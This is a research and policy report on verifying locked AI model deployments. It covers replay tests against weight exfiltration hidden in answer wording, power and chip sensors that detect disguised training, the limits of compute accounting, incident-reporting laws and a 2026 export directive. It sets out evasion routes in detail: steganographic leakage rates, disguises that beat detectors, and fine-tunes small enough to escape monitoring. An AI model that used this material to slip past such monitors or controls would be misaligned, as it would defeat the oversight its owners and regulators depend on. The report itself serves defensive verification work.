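Where replay can't reproduce answers exactly, an intruder who controls the inference server could hide information in the wording of ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a replay test that limits how much information can leave this way. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. At that rate, an intruder could send a one-terabyte model out of a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs in under three days.

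Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, so a verifier can't treat every mismatch as an attack. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after a suspicious answer and falls after a normal one, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below 1% as long as the prompts and software remain similar to those used for calibration.

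The monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed and sent very little information often escaped detection for all 250 answers in the test. On one of the four models, they escaped detection at every rate tested. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates could slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter but would not stop someone from taking a small secret. If an intruder misuses the model where it runs instead of stealing it, that small secret might be the one answer they wanted.

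Two other approaches try to avoid rounding problems altogether. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces the rounded numbers with whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. It shows that honest machines get matching results but leaves a protocol against dishonest ones to future work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the operator prove mathematically that randomly chosen parts of a calculation are correct. The verifier could check a 70-billion-parameter model in 46 seconds without its weights, but the operator's side took about 13.9 hours for one inference.

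AFTUNE already repeats sampled parts of a fine-tuning job. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how sealed records of the job's progress could help an auditor choose which parts to repeat.

### Requests missing from the declaration

Suppose an intruder reaches the bank's inference server without using the gateway, and the answers leave through a tapped cable. The device hashes them along with the rest of the traffic, but they can't be traced to anything in the declared records.

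An honest bank can find undeclared requests without a replay. It has a copy of every hash, so it can rebuild each group of packets from its gateway's request log and look for groups whose hashes don't match. It has to work from the request log because a raw copy of the traffic would include the intruder's packets and match every hash. Hashing takes little enough compute to cover all the traffic, so the sampling formula doesn't limit this check. Cankaya and colleagues designed their scheme to catch dishonest operators, but this check may be its best use against an outsider.

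A dishonest operator could invent a record to explain the traffic, such as a harmless prompt paired with the prohibited answer. If the real prompt came from outside, the device hashed it on arrival, and the false prompt won't match that hash. If the prompt came from inside, only a replay can show that the harmless prompt would not have produced that answer. A replay should show this easily, since Karvonen and colleagues could detect even a wrong random seed within about 100 tokens. But the verifier must first select that record for replay, and the chance of selecting a single request among a million is still 0.3%.

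### Answers that never cross the network

Someone at a console inside the cluster can query the model, read the answer and leave without sending any packets across the tapped links, so the request leaves no recorded traffic to challenge. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device makes it harder to get results out but does not directly prevent hidden work.

At a bank, the position of the taps determines how many people can use the model unrecorded. If the taps are on the building's internet connection, any employee inside the building can do so. They should surround the cluster, so that a request from an office desk has to cross them. Even then, the scheme works only if data has no other way out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses the problem of data leaving without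 passing through the tapped cables.

Cankaya and colleagues partly address this by arguing that if enough declared work passes the checks, the cluster would have had no time left for anything else. This is persuasive for a cluster that runs near full capacity, but a bank's machines may be idle for much of the night. The 600,000-token job in the earlier example would take five minutes at 2,000 tokens a second, the rate the researchers assume for one GPU.

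Baker and colleagues suggest using taps to check that most of a cluster's memory holds known data, such as approved weights. This would leave little room for an undeclared model, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing the approved one. Rounding might expose hidden requests, because adding them to a batch of declared requests can change the last digits of the declared calculations. Cankaya found that an exact replay can detect this change, though some batch sizes give identical results and a replay on a different type of GPU hides the difference. A replay would also miss a hidden request that ran alone.

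### Requests declared as normal service

The bank's security engineer plans to exploit software flaws and asks the model to find them. The request goes through the gateway like any other. The bank stores it, the hashes match, and the replay gives the same answer. Every record is true, so no number of checks will find a false one.

Cankaya and colleagues leave it to a later stage, which their paper doesn't design, to determine whether the recorded work was permitted. Their scheme preserves the evidence for that stage. An insider can't edit or delete an old prompt without creating a mismatch, although a failed disk could also cause one. MIRI suggests that an automated process could examine captured traffic confidentially and confirm, among other things, that nobody had used approved models for forbidden purposes.

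That process would need a classifier, which would make the same errors as the monitors discussed earlier. If it examined 3,200 of the day's million requests and recognised 80% of the prohibited ones, it would have about a 0.26% chance of finding any particular prohibited request. Examining every request would raise that chance to 80%, but the bank would have to send all its employees' prompts to the facility. These figures don't apply to the engineer's request, because it reads like ordinary security work.

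## Can power and chip measurements reveal hidden work?

Someone at a console inside a cluster can use a model without sending anything past a network tap, but the chips still draw current while they work. The pattern of that current can often be used to distinguish training from inference. In four studies in 2026, detectors caught nearly all ordinary training and much of the training that researchers had disguised. None of the studies tried to distinguish prohibited from permitted inference.

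### Why training and inference leave different traces

To answer a prompt, a GPU runs data forward through the model's layers, once to read the prompt and then once for each token of the answer. Training starts with a similar forward pass. The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and finally updates the weights. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this a fundamental constraint, because an operator can't remove the extra work and still train the model. Total energy use alone reveals little, though, because training on a text uses about as much energy as reading three times as much text.

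The timing of the work is more useful. During a weight update, which happens in training but not in inference, the GPU mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update was the clearest sign of training.

When many GPUs train one model, they all compute at the same time in each step and then exchange gradients, so the cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference servers also work in steps, but their power use is less regular because the mix of requests in each batch keeps changing.

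### Measuring at the chip, the cable and the building

Readings from the chip itself are the easiest to collect. Rahman and Tajdari used nine that NVIDIA's management software already provides, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They sampled these once a second and trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to recognise training. A detector trained on eight types of GPU was at least 99% accurate on the ninth. However, an operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need signed readings, attested monitoring software and counters that the operator can't tamper with.

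A verifier can avoid this problem by putting its own sensor on the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the cables feeding one H200 GPU and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They also used a random forest and tested it on models that were not in its training data. They recorded inference only while the GPU was processing prompts, so the results may not apply to a server that spends much of its time generating answers.

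A sensor like this could also expose a locked model's architecture and weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered these from physical signals, and NVIDIA doesn't claim that its design for locked models prevents such leaks. A slower sensor should leak less and would still work. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate in stages to 1/256 of the original.

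The least intrusive place for a meter is on the supply to the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. In their simulation, the main job takes 90% of the peak power used for AI work, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Their detector works in three steps:

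1. It cuts a five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. It measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each piece.
3. It looks for a strong frequency that drifts only slowly from one piece to the next, because a real training run speeds up and slows down a little as it goes.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The researchers based the simulated training on published measurements, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real power traces, so the detector might do worse on a real server.

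### Comparing current with declared work

These three detectors look for training. The detector in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead checks whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. It learns only from recordings of permitted work, which in his tests meant reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, so the verifier doesn't need examples of prohibited work or a guess about how somebody might disguise it. The detector checks the current in five-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and raises an alarm when three of five successive windows look unfamiliar.

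| Study | Hardware | Model sizes | Data | Results without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 | Training runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accurate; wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 17 models, 4 to 21 billion parameters | 930 ordinary recordings and 680 disguised ones | 97% accurate at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
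| Kimpson | One H200 | One model, 168 million parameters | 23.4 hours of current | Flagged all the ordinary training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | None, because the power traces were synthetic | 200 five-minute traces of each kind per test | Caught at least 96% of training, with false alarms set at 1% |

Kimpson's check works only if the recordings cover everything the operator is allowed to do. When he left out idle time, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. In a small side test, recordings from a single day were not enough either. A detector based on four minutes of answer generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm also doesn't mean somebody has trained a model, because ordinary scientific calculations also set it off.

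A contaminated reference recording can stop the check from working without triggering any alarms. Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to watch the recordings being made and to test the monitor occasionally with training runs they know about.

This approach suits a locked model better than most clusters, because the key-release policy already limits the machine to approved programs. The verifier could make new recordings whenever the owner approves a release. It would have to record a machine running in confidential mode, since encrypting data transfers might change the current. A customer who runs several models under varying loads would need many more recordings, and Kimpson did not test how well the check works in that case.

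### How well did disguised training hide?

Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector against 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving it after each round. Some disguises almost completely evaded the original version. Once the detector had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. It did worst against unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked, catching only 43% to 87% of the training. When training ran across several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6%.

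Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, each on all 17 models. Their detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even though it had not seen the disguise before. The fourth involved training an adapter, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a second test, for the brief dip in current during a weight update, raised detection back to at least 98%. They set this test's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their original recordings, but it did cause some when they calibrated it on one part of the recordings and tried it on the rest.

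Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows under each of five disguises. He also hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference, and the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so those are weaker evidence. He did not try the disguised adapter training that caused the other researchers the most trouble, and he did not adjust any of his disguises in response to the detector.

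In the simulated data centre, most disguises barely affected the detector, but the strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. A day-long run spans 288 of these windows. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a full day, they caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, training with the most effective disguises also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

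A detector can do well in one team's tests and badly on another team's recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of a detector, and Kimpson tried both on his own data, using the same GPU model (an H200) and the same kind of coil as they had. The version trained on disguised examples caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also flagged every recording of prompt reading as training. The other version flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the three runs. A verifier would therefore need to test a detector on the operator's own permitted work before relying on it.

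### How many false alarms would a large cluster produce?

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable on one GPU. If the rate carried over unchanged to a cluster of 10,000, the cluster would produce:

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

If each alarm took ten minutes to rule out, about 190 people would have to be working on them at any moment. A bank with 16 GPUs would get about 44 alarms a day, which one or two people could handle, although they might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

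The true rate could be very different. The GPU was idle for about 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that idle time. The monitor covered less than half an hour of declared inference and raised no alarms. With so little data, Kimpson can't rule out a rate during inference that is close to zero, or one as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, which would mean 63,000 an hour on 10,000 busy GPUs. Recording a few weeks of ordinary service would narrow this range and cost far less than installing thousands of sensors that turn out to be unusable.

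Rahman and Tajdari's detector would have a similar problem. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a single check of 10,000 GPUs doing permitted work would wrongly flag 306 of them. A verifier can raise the threshold to reduce this number, but the detector will then miss more training. The verifier could also require an alarm to last for several minutes, which would prevent many brief false alarms but miss some brief fine-tuning jobs.

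Comparing alarms with job records is a better filter. Software could automatically close any alarm that matches an approved job, and staff would investigate only the rest. This doesn't help with false alarms on machines that have no approved training, which are the machines an operator most wants to monitor.

A building meter produces far fewer alarms because there is only one. If it wrongly flags 1% of five-minute windows, it will raise about three false alarms a day. But it can't show which of the 10,000 GPUs to inspect.

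### Compute accounting

Another approach is to ignore the pattern and add up the work. Compute accounting compares the total computation a cluster could have done with the amount its operator declared, and treats the difference as room for hidden work. Energy seems a good basis for this because every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tight a limit it gives. They divide the energy a machine uses, E, into three parts:

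E = (r₁ × declared operations) + (r₂ × hidden operations) + overhead

r₁ and r₂ are the energy used per operation, and the overhead includes idle power and cooling. The meter measures E and the operator declares the first number of operations, but the other quantities are uncertain. The verifier could check that the declared work ran by replaying part of it.

The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely. In measurements on an A100 GPU, one multiplication or addition used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how many bits the chip used for each number. For 16-bit arithmetic alone, the range was still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A verifier who sees high energy use therefore can't tell whether the declared work needed that much energy or whether it needed less and something else ran as well.

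Suppose an A100 declares 16-bit work that fills 42% of its capacity, and that hidden 8-bit operations use at least 0.51 picojoules each. The uncertainty about the declared work could then conceal:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90

This means hidden operations could equal 90% of what the machine could do at 16 bits in the whole period. Uncertainty about the overhead adds another 26 percentage points, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so the 58% of the time left over also has room for 116%. This is the worst case over all levels of declared use. If the declared work really fills the machine, no time is left for hidden work.

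The limit of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. In a practical test, the researchers ran hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The true limit therefore lies somewhere between those figures. Extra knowledge can lower the upper one:

| What the verifier knows, with each row adding to the one above | Hidden work it can't rule out |
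|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two transformer blocks the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| That the machine's overhead was never as low as that of a cold, unused card | 0.059 |

The figure in the second row requires the verifier to know the GPU's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for this is ready to use. Without knowing the clock speed, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1. The figures in the last two rows depend on assumptions about what the cheat is doing. All the figures are for single A100s, and the researchers give none for a whole facility.

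### How small is a fine-tuning job?

Even the strictest of these limits is far too loose to expose a small fine-tuning job. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, trained on 10 million tokens, this gives:

- Operations: 6 × 50 billion × 10 million = 3 × 10^18.
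- Time: 3 × 10^18 ÷ (4 × 10^14 a second) = 7,500 seconds, or about 2.1 accelerator-hours.
- Share of a day's capacity on 10,000 accelerators: 2.1 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.0009%.

The researchers allowed for a 5% error in their own energy readings, which is thousands of times larger than that share. The job could also go unnoticed at a small site. On the bank's 16 GPUs, it would take about 0.5% of a day's capacity, well below the strictest limit of 5.9%. If that limit applied to each GPU separately, two A100s running at their published peak speed would have enough unexplained capacity to complete the whole job in a day.

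Ten million tokens is also more than an intruder needs if they only want to weaken a model's refusals, since earlier researchers did that with a handful of examples. Training an adapter reduces the computation further because the software doesn't have to calculate updates for the original weights. Compute accounting is therefore better suited to detecting large training runs.

### Can the other methods find a brief fine-tune?

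A sensor on each GPU has the best chance of revealing hidden work. The training episodes that Kimpson hid lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and his monitor caught even the shortest, so a short job won't necessarily escape detection. But his model had 168 million parameters and fitted on one GPU. A large locked model is spread over many GPUs, and its training might look different on each. Rahman and Tajdari's results for training across several GPUs are encouraging because they include models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they depend on the operator being unable to falsify the chip readings.

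A building meter is poorly suited to detecting small fine-tuning jobs. The simulation includes these jobs in the background both with and without a large training run, so the detector's threshold treats them as normal. A job on a few chips would also be hard to see. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed a single A100's power use by only about 0.4%, because the strong swings come from many chips pausing together. Spread over 64 accelerators, the job above would take about two minutes, less than half of one measurement window, so the detector could not accumulate evidence as it does during a day-long run.

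The extra computing needed to disguise a run doesn't offer much protection either. Doubling the computing for a run that takes months on thousands of chips might make it too expensive, but a brief fine-tune would take only about four accelerator-hours even after doubling.

Detecting training is most useful on machines where no training should happen. If the approved program can only run inference, a training alarm suggests that someone has exploited the program or is running a different one. Staff can then check the key-release log for an unfamiliar program measurement. On a machine that is allowed to fine-tune, the trace of electrical current would look the same whether the examples were customer-service records or requests for malware, and the job would match an approved entry in the log.

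An intruder who loads an existing adapter or edits the model directly doesn't train anything on the monitored machine. The adapter in the earlier example had 0.39% as many parameters as the matrix it modified, so using it would increase the matrix's computation by about 0.39%. None of the four studies tested whether a sensor can detect an adapter in use, but a change that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in load.

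### Why prohibited inference looks like permitted inference

Suppose two employees at the bank each send a 500-token prompt and receive a 700-token answer. One asks for a summary of a contract, and the other asks how to break into a competitor's network. The GPU uses the same weights and performs almost the same calculations for both. Kimpson's detector would accept both requests because they match the use the operator declared, which is generating answers with the approved model.

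The numbers passing through the chip do differ, and this can affect its power use. On the A100, changing only the values altered the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.88. However, that figure comes from comparing artificial extremes, such as all zeros and patterns chosen to use as much energy as possible. Two passages of English should differ far less in energy use. A server also processes many requests together, so the sensor would record their combined current.

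Mixture-of-experts models leave more evidence of what text they are processing, because they send different tokens through different parts of the network. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from this routing. If a sensor could do the same, the verifier would be reading customers' private prompts and would still need a classifier to identify the prohibited ones.

Power measurements are more useful for finding inference at the wrong time, such as the bank's unapproved job at 02:10 on a spare machine. In the researchers' tests, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, and one training at full load drew about 370. Even a simple meter should therefore show that a supposedly idle machine was busy, and neither the orchestrator's administrator nor someone who had exploited the server could alter the reading. The verifier would have to compare the reading with the work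 declared for that hour, because a detector that accepts inference at any time would raise no alarm.

The bank's security engineer does not need to use an idle machine. A prohibited request sent at eleven in the morning is one of a million that the bank's employees send that day, and the GPUs would have been busy anyway.

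## What do laws and proposed agreements require?

An AI company that learns of misuse of its locked model may have no legal duty to report it. Sensors can't distinguish a prohibited request from a permitted one, so a government would have to rely on reports from people who can read the request. The main frontier model rules in California, New York and the European Union require few such reports. They focus mainly on model weights and serious harm.

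### California, New York and the EU code

California's SB 53 requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), but only if the event results in death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

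"Access to the weights" probably does not cover someone who only sends prompts, because that person never sees the weights the model uses to answer. A regulator could argue that running the model is a form of access, but the neighbouring words, "modification" and "exfiltration", suggest that the legislature meant access to the weights themselves. Full fine-tuning is easier to classify because it modifies the weights. An adapter does not change them, so a company could argue that nobody had modified the weights, even if the model had stopped refusing prohibited requests.

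SB 53 also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must happen in one of a few ways, such as through expert help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition may not cover an attack that a person carries out using an exploit they got from a model. The other ways involve loss of control and models that evade their developer's safeguards.

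Under this definition, the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was probably not a reportable incident, since there are no reports that the group took weights or hurt anyone.

Similarly, the law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, but this security duty doesn't list unauthorised use.

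New York nearly adopted a much broader rule. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the act, in which a "safety incident" could be "unauthorized use" of the model or a critical failure of the controls on who can modify it. The event only had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. This definition would have covered both an intruder's prompts and an unapproved adapter that met this test.

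New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The definition in the amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, opens with the same words as California's about access, modification and exfiltration. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* summarises the definition as unauthorised access to weights that causes harm. The amendment simplifies reporting for companies that work in both states, but it removed the clause that dealt most directly with misuse of a model on the hardware where it already runs.

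The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for providers of the most capable models. The chapter's sixth commitment, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to protect models and their physical infrastructure against risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Because the commitment lists access separately from theft and does not limit it to the weights, it can reasonably cover someone who takes over a serving stack. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection against insider threats among the measures that signatories may need.

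The code's reporting duty still depends on consequences, although signatories need only reasonably suspect that the model caused them. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That category doesn't require an injury, so it is the most likely to cover an intrusion in which nobody takes the weights, provided the company decides that the breach was serious.

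| Rule | Prompts by an intruder, no weights taken | Unauthorised fine-tuning | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable unless catastrophic harm follows | Reportable if it modifies the weights and someone dies or is injured; unclear for an adapter | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably the same | Similar, if harm follows | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
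| EU code | Reportable if it amounts to a serious incident, perhaps as a cybersecurity breach | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious breach |

The California deadlines come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These deadlines start only when the developer learns of a problem. If a locked model runs in a bank's data centre and the developer can't see the requests, the bank may discover misuse months before the developer does, and none of these rules requires the bank to report it to the authorities. The developer could close that gap with a contract requiring the operator to tell it about any unexplained key release, altered adapter or bypassed filter within a day, whether or not harm followed. Many reports would turn out to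 be about crashed machines or mislabelled jobs, but the developer could also learn of an intruder before anyone was hurt.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

The American government has also tried to control access to models directly. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with additional safeguards, particularly against its use for cyberattacks. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located".

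The order included "deemed exports". American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The restriction therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The company disabled both models for every customer that day. It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

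The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak, a way of using prompts to get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the examples it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The dispute was about what people could make the model do on Anthropic's own servers, but the government used a law designed to control where technology goes and who receives it.

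#### Did the letter treat access as an export?

In practice the licence order covered remote access, although it doesn't mention prompts or hosted access. It names exports, transfers and deemed exports of the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes other passages about "sending or taking" a model out of the country and about "release of the model" to a foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) concludes that the department was treating remote access as a release.

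Lutnick's next letter supports that reading. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement for transfers of Mythos 5 to a list of named entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown adds that the exemption covered these entities' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic described the entities as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They would presumably use the model as customers, without receiving its weights, so their foreign employees would have needed an exemption only if such use counted as a release.

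The legal basis for this is weak. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told companies in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau wrote that potential access to technology is not a release if the access does not reveal the technology. A customer who sends Claude a question sees the answer but not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

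One could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make selling a program a release of its source code, the possibility of copying a model probably shouldn't make every answer a release of the model.

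Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best, but a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Some outputs might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing a cyberweapon, for example. A ban on all foreign access would go much further, and the government would have to argue that the model's safeguards were too weak for a narrower control to work.

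Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The bill suggests that many legislators did not think the bureau already had this power.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer had already sued. Because of the withdrawal, the courts may never decide whether access to the models was an export.

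A company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch off access within hours, as Anthropic did. With a locked model in a foreign data centre, it would be easier to decide whether an export had taken place, because sending encrypted weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a prompt does. But complying would be harder. If the government later objected to the people using the weights, the owner could refuse to release the key again, but this might have no effect until the machines restarted. The owner might also not know which of the operator's employees were foreign nationals.

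### What should states promise each other?

Suppose a company places a locked model in a data centre in another country, and the two governments agree not to transfer the weights to anyone else. The host country could keep that agreement while its intelligence service used the model to plan cyberattacks, or while an operator trained the model to stop refusing such requests.

A promise about use would address that, but the governments would have to specify the use and the evidence.

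| Promise | What it adds | Evidence that could support it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't move the weights off approved machines | Protection against a permanent copy | Key-release records and limits on outgoing data | All use of the model where it is |
| Don't fine-tune the model or load unsigned adapters | Protection against weakened refusals | Attested adapter lists and power measurements | Edits made in memory without training |
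| Admit only named users, through a recorded gateway | Protection against undeclared requests | Outside witnesses for the logs, and recorded traffic | Requests from a console inside the cluster |
| Don't use the model for cyberattacks | Protection against the prohibited use itself | Review of the prompts and answers | Requests that resemble defensive work |

The other government probably cares most about the last promise, which is also the hardest to check because a prompt may not reveal what the user intends. The two governments would do better to combine it with the narrower promises, which inspectors can check without guessing anyone's intent. A breach of a narrower promise could also justify an inspection before anyone had proved an attack.

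In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues propose a system of checks with three parts: workload certificates that describe declared jobs, special hardware in data centres that separately records what the chips and cables were doing, and a facility, verified by both sides, where the parties can examine confidential evidence together. Each addition deals with a weakness in the one before.

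Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses the chips' own security features, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The human layers are especially useful against misuse of a model on the hardware it is locked to, because a coworker may know why someone asked for a piece of code even when no sensor or log records the reason.

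Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. For example, a government could station inspectors at a data centre rather than wait for a trusted monitoring chip. Inspectors are well suited to counting machines, finding an undeclared cable or checking who has entered a server room. To detect prohibited prompts, however, they would have to read what people were asking, which is the access a host is least likely to grant.

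### When the host breaks the promise

Most security measures depend on the operator wanting to catch the intruder. If the operator is the intruder, it can give a prohibited job an ordinary ticket, supply a second approver and tell its staff that the work is secret. The model's owner would see a valid measurement, a matching key release and a complete set of approvals.

A host government can also order the operator to cooperate, forbid employees to talk, delay an inspector's visa or take control of the building. The June directive is a mild example of how quietly a government can intervene in a company's service. Commerce doesn't publish such letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Outsiders learned of this one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained the text. S&P Global (2026) reported that other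 government agencies had not reviewed the order, and that the bureau's head said the rules did not require that review.

The incident laws in California and New York both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A foreign partner therefore could not rely on either law to expose a use that the American government considered lawful. The exclusion may be sensible in a state law, since a state is badly placed to supervise the national government.

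If the agreement penalises only proven misuse, a guilty host can avoid the penalty by withholding the proof. The agreement therefore also has to penalise a failure to provide evidence. The parties could treat that failure as a breach in its own right, so that an unexplained gap in the usage statements, a disconnected sensor or a refused inspection would entitle the owner to stop releasing the key.

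Sensors sometimes fail, so the parties would have to allow some gaps in monitoring. Even a short gap would let a dishonest host cheat. The small fine-tuning job described earlier needs about two minutes on 64 accelerators, so one excused hour would be enough for roughly 30 such jobs. A better rule would require the machines to stop serving when the sensor fails and stay offline until it works again. An honest host would have more outages under this rule, and might reasonably ask the owner to pay for spare sensors.

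Withholding the key won't recover answers that the host already has. Without the short-lived keys described earlier, a host that openly breaks the agreement can also keep using machines that are already running for as long as they last. The owner's remaining options are political, such as sanctions or refusing to supply later models. These may deter a host that expects to need the next version, but they won't do much against one that wants a few answers during a war.

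### How much should a verifier see?

The host will have good reasons to limit inspections, because a cluster's records can reveal trade secrets, the model's design and the private prompts of people uninvolved in the dispute. California already recognises part of this problem. Under the provision published by CounselStack, officials who pass an incident report on to other parts of government must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

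National security is the most difficult objection, because the most worrying use may also be the most secret. A government is unlikely to let a rival read its military's requests, and it might ask to exempt a classified part of the cluster. Even a small exemption could make a promise about how a model is used ineffective. If 5% of a 10,000-accelerator cluster were exempt, those 500 chips could in principle finish the earlier fine-tuning job in about 15 seconds. The same exemption would matter much less in a treaty limiting training runs that take months. A model's owner could instead refuse to release its key to exempt machines, so the host would have to use another model for classified work.

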